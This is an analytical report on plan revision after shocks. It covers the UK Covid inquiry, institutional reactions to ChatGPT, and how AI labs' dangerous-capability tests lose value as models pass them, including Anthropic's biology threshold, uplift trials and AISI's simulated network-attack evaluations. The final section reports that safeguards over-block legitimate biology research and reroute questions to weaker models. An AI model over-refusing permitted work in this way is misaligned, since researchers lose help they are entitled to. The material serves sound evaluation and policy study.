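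Hallett regards lockdown as a last resort and acknowledges that some people would never use it. But she argues that as long as it remained possible, ministers should have worked out beforehand what would justify it and what might make it unnecessary. The British government erred first by ignoring the evidence against its plan for years, and then by dropping the whole plan in a few weeks. It had to settle questions of proportion and cost during the emergency.

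### The cost of a week

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published on 20 November 2025, covers decisions made during the pandemic and finds that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It accepts that the lockdowns saved lives but holds that the governments' own acts and omissions made them inevitable. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* attributes part of the delay to the governments underestimating the threat in early 2020, a mistake made worse by misleading assurances from the health department and the widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. Confidence in the old plan had discouraged close examination of the new evidence.

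In the inquiry's view, a compulsory lockdown was already unavoidable when ministers first considered one. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that it might not have been needed if the government had brought in social distancing and household isolation before 16 March. Hallett called February 2020 a "lost month", according to Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*.

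The BMA, the British doctors' union, reports in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* that, according to modelling, starting lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%.

A rough calculation, far simpler than the inquiry's modelling, assumes that first-wave deaths are proportional to the number of infections when lockdown begins. Starting a week earlier then cuts deaths by 48% if infections were doubling about every 7.4 days, by 73% if they were doubling twice as fast, and by 28% if they were doubling half as fast. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly the virus was spreading that week, when many people were already changing their behaviour. Vallance told the inquiry's earlier hearings that evidence on such measures contains so much "noise" that it is hard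 to isolate the effect of any one of them.

The estimate also ends in July, when an earlier lockdown would have left more people uninfected and so open to infection in the next wave. Some of the 23,000 would have survived until vaccines arrived, but others might have died that winter. The figure excludes any harm from the lockdown itself, although the inquiry thinks earlier restrictions might have made it shorter. Delay still looks harmful, because infections were rising and each doubling made the wave larger, but 23,000 is better read as a rough estimate of scale than as an exact count.

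Planners can also use this arithmetic to estimate the harm from revising slowly, which depends on the length of the delay divided by the doubling time. A week's delay did a lot of harm in March 2020 because the doubling time was roughly a week.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan had also rewritten their plans after outbreaks, but their outbreaks were of dangerous coronaviruses. After MERS, South Korea added hospital beds for isolation and developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 cases appeared in January 2020, it found and isolated infected people fast. Taiwan, which had prepared after SARS, could identify people who might have been exposed within days, and it required them to quarantine. It also restricted international travel early. In Britain, by contrast, Public Health England had said in 2017 that it was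 unlikely to use private laboratories for extra capacity.

Hallett's account of the two countries relies largely on written evidence from Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018. BBC News reports that Hunt said Britain might have avoided its first lockdown by learning from abroad. His claim is somewhat more credible because it is an admission, since his own department had not written the South Korean briefing paper.

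The comparison refutes the 2011 strategy's assumption that containment was almost certainly impossible. South Korea and Taiwan achieved it for long enough to matter. But the comparison can't show that the same measures would have worked in Britain. Inquiries single out these two countries because they did well, and people in both remembered a frightening outbreak, which may have made them readier to accept quarantine. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the success came from the rewritten plans.

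Luck may also have played a part. Britain had rewritten its plan after a mild influenza and prepared for more influenza, while South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for another coronavirus, which is what arrived. If the next pandemic had been influenza, their plans might have looked less farsighted, though laboratories and isolation beds are useful against many diseases.

The same lesson was available to British officials, although SARS had barely touched the UK. In 2005, fifteen years before Covid-19, the Health Protection Agency reviewed the SARS epidemic and reported that contact tracing and quarantine had controlled it without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. South Korea and Taiwan also had recent experience of outbreaks, which made the expense of preparing easy to justify.

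### The remedies, and what Britain has done with them

Hallett made ten recommendations, including that the government should stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. At least every three years, it should reassess the substance of its civil emergency strategy and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise that runs from the first outbreak through several waves. Within three months of any exercise it should publish the findings, and within six months an action plan stating who will do what. "Red teams" of outside experts should regularly scrutinise plans and advice and challenge official assumptions. A new independent body should advise on the whole system's preparedness.

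More frequent exercises alone would probably have achieved little, because British authorities held about a dozen between 2003 and 2018 and kept finding the same weaknesses. The publication deadlines address the cause more directly. The national association of local councils did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022, and its chief executive said that knowing about the possible role of quarantine would have changed local planning.

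Red teams address a different failure, a lack of debate. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including diseases other than influenza in the strategy. An outsider might have started one. But a red team also needs someone with a duty to answer it, because criticism can be ignored even when it comes from senior officials. Mark Walport, Vallance's predecessor, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that the national risk assessment was doing too little to drive prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

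The UK government added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, which HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* describes as the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, involving every government department. The government published the replacement for its 2011 strategy on 25 March 2026, six years and two days after the first lockdown order. In the part that applies to England, the UK government (2026) says it wants to be able to adapt to any future threat and is "not just preparing for the pandemic we just had". About £1 billion of investment in health protection supports the strategy, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

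This is a change from a document about one disease towards capabilities that could be used against several. The Faculty of Public Health (FPH, 2026) called it an important step forward but asked for clearer governance and lasting support for the workforce. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* uses early findings from Pegasus but schedules the full report for winter 2026, about a year after the exercise, although the inquiry had asked for it within three months.

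### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Reviews every three years would have covered the 2011 strategy at least twice before Covid-19, but they are far too slow for AI plans. The time horizon that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to measure AI hacking ability would grow about 23-fold between reviews if it doubled every eight months, and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Pandemics also have a clear onset. Doctors in Wuhan detected a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in late December 2019, and scientists then identified a new virus. Governments disagreed about how bad it would be, but they didn't have to argue about whether anything had happened. After a suspected AI capability jump, as with Claude Mythos Preview, the first results can leave it unclear how large the jump is and what it means. An AI plan therefore has to define its own starting point, while a pandemic plan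 can tell a health ministry to act when the outbreak begins.

Governments also broadly agree that deaths are a measure of a pandemic's harm, even though counts differ widely. About 7 million Covid-19 deaths had been reported worldwide by March 2024, compared with an estimated 22 million excess deaths. This agreement allowed the inquiry to estimate, however uncertainly, how many deaths one week's delay caused. Harm from AI has no common unit, since it takes forms as different as stolen data and lost jobs, and benchmark scores measure ability rather than damage. An inquiry into a slow response to AI would have to decide what to count before it could estimate the harm caused by the delay.

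## What did companies, schools and governments change after ChatGPT?

Unlike most AI surprises, ChatGPT has an exact date. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within weeks organizations were revising their plans because of it. ChatGPT ran on older technology, a model from the GPT-3.5 family that OpenAI had finished training early in 2022. Software developers could already pay to use close relatives of that model. OpenAI had even planned to call the product "Chat With GPT-3.5", according to Mayne's *My interview with the team who made ChatGPT*.

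People took up ChatGPT faster than OpenAI's employees expected. They had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million in five days, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, so even the highest guess was at most a tenth of the actual number. John Schulman, one of its makers, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that he had expected a following but not mainstream popularity. Most of the plans that ChatGPT upset had also misjudged how many people would use AI and how soon.

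### Google hurries out what it had held back

In 2022 Google planned to move slowly on chatbots. Its researchers had developed the technology at the heart of ChatGPT, and it had built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but offered it to only a few people. That December Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, told staff that Google had more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving more conservatively, according to Slashdot. Google also had a commercial reason for caution. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue and that chatbots were poorly suited to adverts, because someone who gets a complete answer has little reason to click on a link.

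People used ChatGPT despite its mistakes, so Google had less reason to go slowly for fear that the public would reject a flawed chatbot. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a panel of Google executives met to review the company's AI projects, and management declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai later said the phrase wasn't his, though Fortune (2023) points out that he didn't deny the emergency. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI products in time for its May conference. It planned more than 20 new products for 2023, according to a New York Times story that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Pichai also invited the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, to review the strategy.

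Google accepted more risk as well. Through a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", it pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products sooner, and it planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take, according to the Khaleej Times. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for a search engine with chatbot features, while for other products it would try to curb hate speech and misinformation without aiming to prevent them.

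On 20 April 2023, 141 days after ChatGPT's release, Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2023) promised faster progress and safer development.

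Google's reorganization probably looked like a failure after a year, but by 2026 it looked like a success. In 2024 Google added AI-written answers to search, the product for which it had set itself the stricter standard, and some of them advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. In May 2026 its Gemini chatbot had 900 million regular users, about as many as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). By October it had a billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The search business also grew despite chatbots, with search and related revenue up 12% in a year to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would come to about 1.7 times the New York Times' January 2023 figure of $149 billion for the search business.

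It is hard to say how much of this the merger achieved, because Google also had other ways to reach users. It owned the world's most visited website, where it showed AI answers to everyone with no way to opt out, and Gemini comes with Android phones. A strong response can also fail. Microsoft responded to the smartphone by releasing its own phones and paying $7.2 billion for Nokia's phone business, and it still lost the market. Of Google's actions in those months, the hurried ethics reviews look most like an overreaction, although any link to the search errors of 2024 is a guess.

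### Europe adds a category to a half-written law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT was released. The draft regulated AI systems according to their use, with strict duties for software that ranked job applicants and almost none for spam filters. Chatbots are hard to classify this way because the same model can have many uses, including both of these.

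EU legislators were already working on rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release. Its text covered general-purpose AI but left the details to later rules. In June 2023, the European Parliament went further and wrote specific duties for the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties in November and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023.

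Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it covers models that SB 53 does not. The Commission can also change it without reopening the Act. Planners who expect a number to go out of date can copy this arrangement, which keeps the duties in the law and lets officials adjust the threshold for who must meet them.

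Europe has since changed the Act's timetable, in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices gets an extra year, until August 2028. The deadlines moved mainly because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. Legislators did not change the general-purpose duties, which had applied since August 2025.

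The model rules that legislators added midway took effect on schedule, while the high-risk rules at the centre of the original plan were postponed by 16 months. This is probably because the model rules bind a small number of developers, whereas the high-risk rules affect employers, police forces, banks and manufacturers, who need agreed standards for very different products. The amendments took effect only six days before the old deadline, so companies that had prepared on time spent money that latecomers could put off.

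A delay with a stated reason and a new date is a much smaller change than repeal. Legislators kept the high-risk duties and added a ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent. They also rejected a Commission proposal to exempt companies from registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. But missing standards can't explain why legislators weakened one commitment. Companies had been obliged to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now the Commission and member states only support them in doing so.

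### New York's schools ban ChatGPT, welcome it and restrict it again

New York City runs the largest school system in the United States. Its chancellor at the time, David Banks, had expected to spend 2023 on reading, preparation for well-paid jobs and safe schools. Banks said in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that technology then disrupted "our best-laid plans". The education department blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 after schools asked it to, according to Government Technology. Officials confirmed the block in January, citing harm to learning and doubts about safety and accuracy, Chalkbeat reported in *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*.

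The ban was less strict than its reputation suggests. Principals could request access to ChatGPT, as they could for YouTube and Netflix. The block covered only the department's devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT for homework on their own phones.

Banks reversed course in May 2023, about five months after the block. He said the initial caution was justified but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential, and he promised teachers examples and a toolkit. That October the city announced an AI Policy Lab, which *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) described as a striking turnabout.

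The city's education department did not release even preliminary guidelines on AI until March 2026, almost three years after the reversal. By the spring of 2025, staff at one Manhattan school were holding several meetings a week with students they suspected of misusing AI, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's Education Dept. is releasing a long-awaited AI policy* (2026). As Chalkbeat described them, the guidelines banned the use of AI for decisions such as grading and discipline, allowed it for brainstorming lesson plans, and required close oversight for cases in between. Nearly all student use fell into that middle category, which left the decision to individual teachers, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). Free tools were the obvious choice for students, but they didn't have to pass the privacy and security review that applied to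 products the schools paid for.

Parents objected, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". On 2 September 2026 the city banned student-facing generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) for one year, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school students can use five approved tools in supervised pilots. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are banned in every grade (Hidalgo, *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, 2026). On the same day, Los Angeles, which had also banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and later relaxed the ban, announced a one-year moratorium for all its students.

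Hidalgo credits organized parents with forcing the change, and a majority of the City Council had already endorsed a pause. The change therefore came from political pressure that had built up while the city had no policy, not from a new capability jump.

The 2026 ban is stricter than the first but better designed for revision. The 2022 block had no end date, and the city assigned nobody to find out whether it worked. The new ban expires after a year, during which a coalition of students, teachers, parents and experts will study its effects and recommend what to do next. But the coalition will struggle to measure much. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using, so there is no baseline. Teachers campaigning for a full moratorium complain that the policy has no metrics for judging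 the tools. Some of the pilots are also very small. Students may use the reading tool for at most 15 minutes a week, which is unlikely to show a clear effect on learning within a year.

In Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like*, an education researcher praises the city for treating AI as a systematic experiment, because academic research will come too late to guide it. Google was founded in 1998, but the first peer-reviewed techniques shown to help children tell truth from fiction online appeared in 2019. At that pace, schools that wait for settled science on chatbots could wait until the 2040s. The city's own data may be the best it gets for years, which makes the missing baseline more serious.

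### Britain adds a testing institute to a light-touch plan

The UK government published its plan for AI, the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. It proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles in their own fields, with no new law or regulator. The government had set out this approach in July 2022 and kept it after ChatGPT suddenly became popular.

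In April 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and two weeks later he announced a global summit on AI safety. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a state body that would test such models itself. That year several AI labs published their first safety frameworks, and OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling superhuman AI.

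ChatGPT was only part of the reason for Britain's shift. OpenAI released GPT-4, a clearly more capable model, two weeks before the white paper, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. By the time Sunak acted, AI models had become more capable as well as more widely used.

The UK government never withdrew its AI white paper. In its February 2024 response to the consultation, it still preferred existing regulators to a new statute. It kept its rules and set up the AI Safety Institute to help find out whether they were adequate. This was easier than rewriting the law, and it didn't require ministers to decide in 2023 how dangerous AI would become. But the institute had no legal power to demand a model from a lab, so it depended on voluntary access.

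Critics argued in 2023 that the summit's focus on extreme risks distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. The government moved further from those concerns in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and took bias out of its work. The institute's hacking tests have since justified at least that part of the investment, because they showed Britain in 2026 that its published estimate of an eight-month doubling time was already far too long.

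### Ordinary firms shorten their reviews

Most companies had to decide how far ahead to plan. The evidence about what they did is much weaker than for Google or New York, because much of it comes from consultants and suppliers describing their own customers. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, collected several such accounts. CGS Immersive predicted that AI would make any plan longer than two years obsolete, and the advisory firm Grant Thornton reported that cycles of six to eight weeks were replacing multi-year projects. Neither figure shows how many companies changed.

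Michael Yaziji, a professor at the business school IMD, argues in the school's *When AI evolves quarterly, but your organization plans annually* (2026) that organizations should plan faster, because AI changes within months while they plan budgets, staffing and systems three to five years ahead. At one large unnamed company he describes, the marketing department used ChatGPT for six months despite a company-wide ban, because the IT department had put off a decision until the third quarter. A contract-analysis tool at the same company took three months to approve and was two versions out of date when it arrived. These stories are plausible, but Yaziji gives the length of AI's cycle as three to nine months in one place and six to twelve in another, so the mismatch he describes is an impression he hasn't measured.

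Yaziji proposes giving each department a budget and letting it choose its own mix of people and AI, at its own speed. Central management would define the results it wants, ensure that data can pass between systems, and keep control of ethics, security and finance. This would have solved the marketing department's problem, but he admits that it would also produce duplicated and incompatible tools. It would also make the central rules harder to enforce, because more people would be choosing software.

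TD Synnex, a technology distributor, kept a vision covering several years because the business still needs to know where technology is heading, its chief information officer, Kristie Grinnell, told CIO Dive. The company adds shorter planning periods to that vision and defines success by outcomes, not by particular tools. A company that plans to answer customers within an hour, rather than to install a particular chatbot by June, can change models every few months without changing the plan.

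Neither article compares firms that shortened their cycles with similar firms that didn't, so they can't show whether shorter cycles help. Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 study of decision-making at eight firms in the microcomputer industry, which was also changing fast, offers some support. The firms that decided quickly performed better, but they also used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. However, she studied how fast managers decide, not how often they reopen a plan, and eight firms is a small sample.

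There is also a statistical reason to be wary of very short reviews. Suppose the benefit of a new tool varies randomly from week to week. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks, so the ratio between a six-week review and a yearly one is:

√(52 ÷ 6) ≈ 2.9

A company that judges the tool every six weeks therefore sees results almost three times as noisy as one that judges it once a year, and it will sometimes drop a good tool after a bad month. Google's reorganization took about three years to pay off, so it would have looked even worse on that schedule. Six weeks is long enough to notice that a better product has come out, but judging whether a new way of working has succeeded usually takes longer.

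### Which changes lasted

| Organization | First change after ChatGPT | Later change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Emergency and reassigned staff, within a month | Merged research groups, 5 months | Merged lab remains |
| European Union | Parliament's duties for model developers, 6 months | Agreed Act, 12 months | Model rules in force, high-risk rules delayed |
| New York City schools | Block, within a month | Reversal, 5 to 6 months | New one-year ban, 45 months after ChatGPT |
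| United Kingdom | Taskforce, 5 months | Testing institute, 11 months | Institute remains under a new name |

The fastest reactions were the shortest-lived. Google intended its emergency staffing to last only until its May conference, and New York's first block lasted about five months. Google's merged lab, Europe's legal category for general-purpose models and Britain's testing institute came between five months and a year after ChatGPT's release, and all three still exist. New York lifted its block at about the same time as Google's merger, but it didn't replace the block with rules, and the city has since restricted AI again. Survival is only weak evidence that a change was right, because organizations rarely abolish what they have just built. Continued use is stronger evidence. Google's merged lab builds the company's main models, and the British institute's results reach the officials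 responsible for the country's cyber defence.

New York's experience shows how hard it is to identify an overreaction at the time. In 2023 the block looked like panic, and lifting it seemed sensible. The department's concern about accuracy has weakened as models have improved, but its concern about learning has not been resolved, and the city now has a broader ban than the one it came to regret. Its worst mistake was probably going from May 2023 to March 2026 without replacing the policy it had dropped. Mills Rodrigo expects parents to resist if either city tries to lift its restrictions again, so the coalition's report next year will have to persuade people who have already seen one reversal.

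## What becomes of a safety threshold when models pass the tests behind it?

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. Frameworks like Anthropic's depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards, and the lab uses tests to decide whether a model has reached one. Labs measure their models constantly, but the models keep outgrowing the tests. Once a model passes every test, the lab can no longer tell which side of the threshold it is on.

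### How tests wear out

When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable used tools, so the gap overstates how much the models alone improved. Scores have risen faster on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which humans could solve every environment. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

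A test can also stop being a reliable measure before models master it. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. After the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI looked for the reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as checks that rejected correct solutions. About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%. But every frontier model OpenAI tested had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training and could reproduce details of them.

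OpenAI stopped reporting the scores in February 2026 and recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, criticized the choice the next day. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation four and a half months later, on 8 July, because almost 30% of the new test's tasks were broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

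Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while faulty checks make it look less capable, so a lab trying to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous should worry more about faulty checks. In May 2025 Anthropic used 42 of the harder SWE-bench Verified problems to help judge how well Claude Opus 4 could work on its own. The threshold was half of them, or 21, and the model solved 16.6 on average. If ten of the 42 had been impossible to pass fairly, the model would have needed to solve 21 of the other 32, or 66%, to reach the threshold.

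### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a public report on the model's testing, Anthropic distinguished between ruling a dangerous capability out and ruling it in. A rule-out test checks for an ability that any dangerous model would need, such as answering questions about virology. A model that fails is below the threshold, but one that passes may still be harmless, because making a weapon takes more than correct answers. Ruling a capability in usually takes a trial in which people attempt a realistic task with and without the model's help. Such trials are much harder to run, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

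Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model with that ability would pass a virology quiz 99% of the time, but models have improved enough that 90% of harmless ones now pass too. A pass therefore raises the lab's estimate only from 20% to 22%. A fail would cut it to about 2%, but the lab has only about an 8% chance of seeing one.

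### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic's policy was built on if-then commitments, promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological or other mass-casualty weapons. A model that reached it needed a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the safeguards were also required if the company hadn't yet shown that the model was far enough below the threshold.

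By May 2025 the quick tests could no longer resolve that uncertainty. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions with images, human experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic's previous model had already beaten them. Claude Opus 4 also matched or beat people on three of four sets of laboratory questions. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below Anthropic's limit of 27.

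In Anthropic's most realistic test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside specialists graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was below the lower limit, but the company judged it too close to rule out the danger.

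That was a sensible judgement, because the groups were so small. Anthropic gave each average as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the uncertainty in the control group's average, the true improvement could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3 times. If it is the spread between individuals, the average of nine people is uncertain by about 4 points, which gives a range of 2.2 to 3.0. Both ranges include the 2.8 limit. The upper limit had a different flaw. Nobody can score more than 100%, so with a control group at 25% the improvement could never exceed 4 times, which is below the result that Anthropic had said would show significant risk.

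Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards that month. Automated filters check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons information, and more than 100 security controls protect the model from theft. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company calling the move a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded the model was below the threshold.

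### The laboratory trial

Anthropic was already helping to fund research that might settle the question. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, in which access to Claude made no visible difference. The pilot had only eight participants, all of whom did surprisingly well. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings together the main AI developers, and the charity Sentinel Bio then paid for a much larger trial by the research group Active Site.

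*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants used low-risk materials to work on tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trained in safety and in using AI, but not in the biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

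The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with smaller steps. People with AI succeeded more often at growing human cells, 69% against 55%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis devised after the main results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

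That range is wide, from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had chosen the trial's size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is still evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, at least for novices.

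AI companies released newer models before the trial ended. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, biosafety and national security experts had to review the findings before publication. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its laboratory evidence remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish, and gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the same day.

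Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy that month.

### Harder tests and how long they last

When models pass a test, the obvious remedy is a harder one. Britain's AISI has been building harder hacking tests since 2023. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI concluded that test networks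 without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and planned tougher ones. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten one of the tougher networks.

Harder biology tests have the same problem. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a test of practical computer work rather than knowledge. Frontier models consistently matched or outperformed PhD biologists on the test's well-documented procedures.

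A planner can estimate how long a test will last and compare that with the length of the plan. The calculation uses odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer, because a percentage score slows down as it nears 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam the odds rose from 0.087 (a score of 8%) to 2.88 (74.2%) in 22 months. If they keep growing at that rate, and the test stops being useful at 90%, where the odds are 9, its useful life is:

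22 × ln(9 ÷ 0.087) ÷ ln(2.88 ÷ 0.087) ≈ 29 months

The same calculation gives about 10 months for ARC-AGI-3, starting from 1% and using GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup. For the two coding tests, the table uses the time until OpenAI dropped them.

| Test | Useful life | Number needed, one after another, for a five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 29 months | 3 |
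| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | 4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | about 10 months | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, as OpenAI's recommended test | 4.5 months | 14 |

A rule-out test can no longer rule out danger once a model reaches the safe limit, even if the test still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. A lab that treated any score below 50% on Humanity's Last Exam as safe could have used the test this way for only about 15 months. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored only 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test in September 2026, so that test can still show which models are better. But models had exceeded the experts' score of 22.1% before Claude Opus 4 appeared, and exceeding it has given Anthropic little information about danger since then.

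Building a replacement also takes time. Suppose a five-year safety plan relies on tests that each take 12 months to build and remain useful for 18 months before models pass them. If the lab starts each replacement only when models pass the old test, it has a working test in months 0 to 18 and 30 to 48, and none for the other 24 months, or 40% of the plan. To avoid any gap, it must start on the next test six months after adopting the current one. If tests remain useful for only 10 months, it must start on each replacement two months before the current test is even in use.

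Trials with human participants are harder to replace in time. They can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* proposes repeating its trial regularly, using the mid-2025 result as a baseline. Each result would still come late, but a series would show whether the benefit to novices is growing.

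### Acting before the proof arrives

Anthropic adopted precautionary safeguards without first determining whether the model was dangerous, so protection would already be in place if it was, though the safeguards might prove unnecessary.

Safeguards also hindered legitimate users. Interviews for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the American security nonprofit NTI, suggest that safeguards often block beneficial biology research. Forkast reported that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, sent many biology questions to a less capable model. An update reduced these transfers by about 85% for harmless questions, but virology and drug design questions still went to the weaker model, and Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic is trying to reduce the problem by giving vetted researchers access to a less restricted version.

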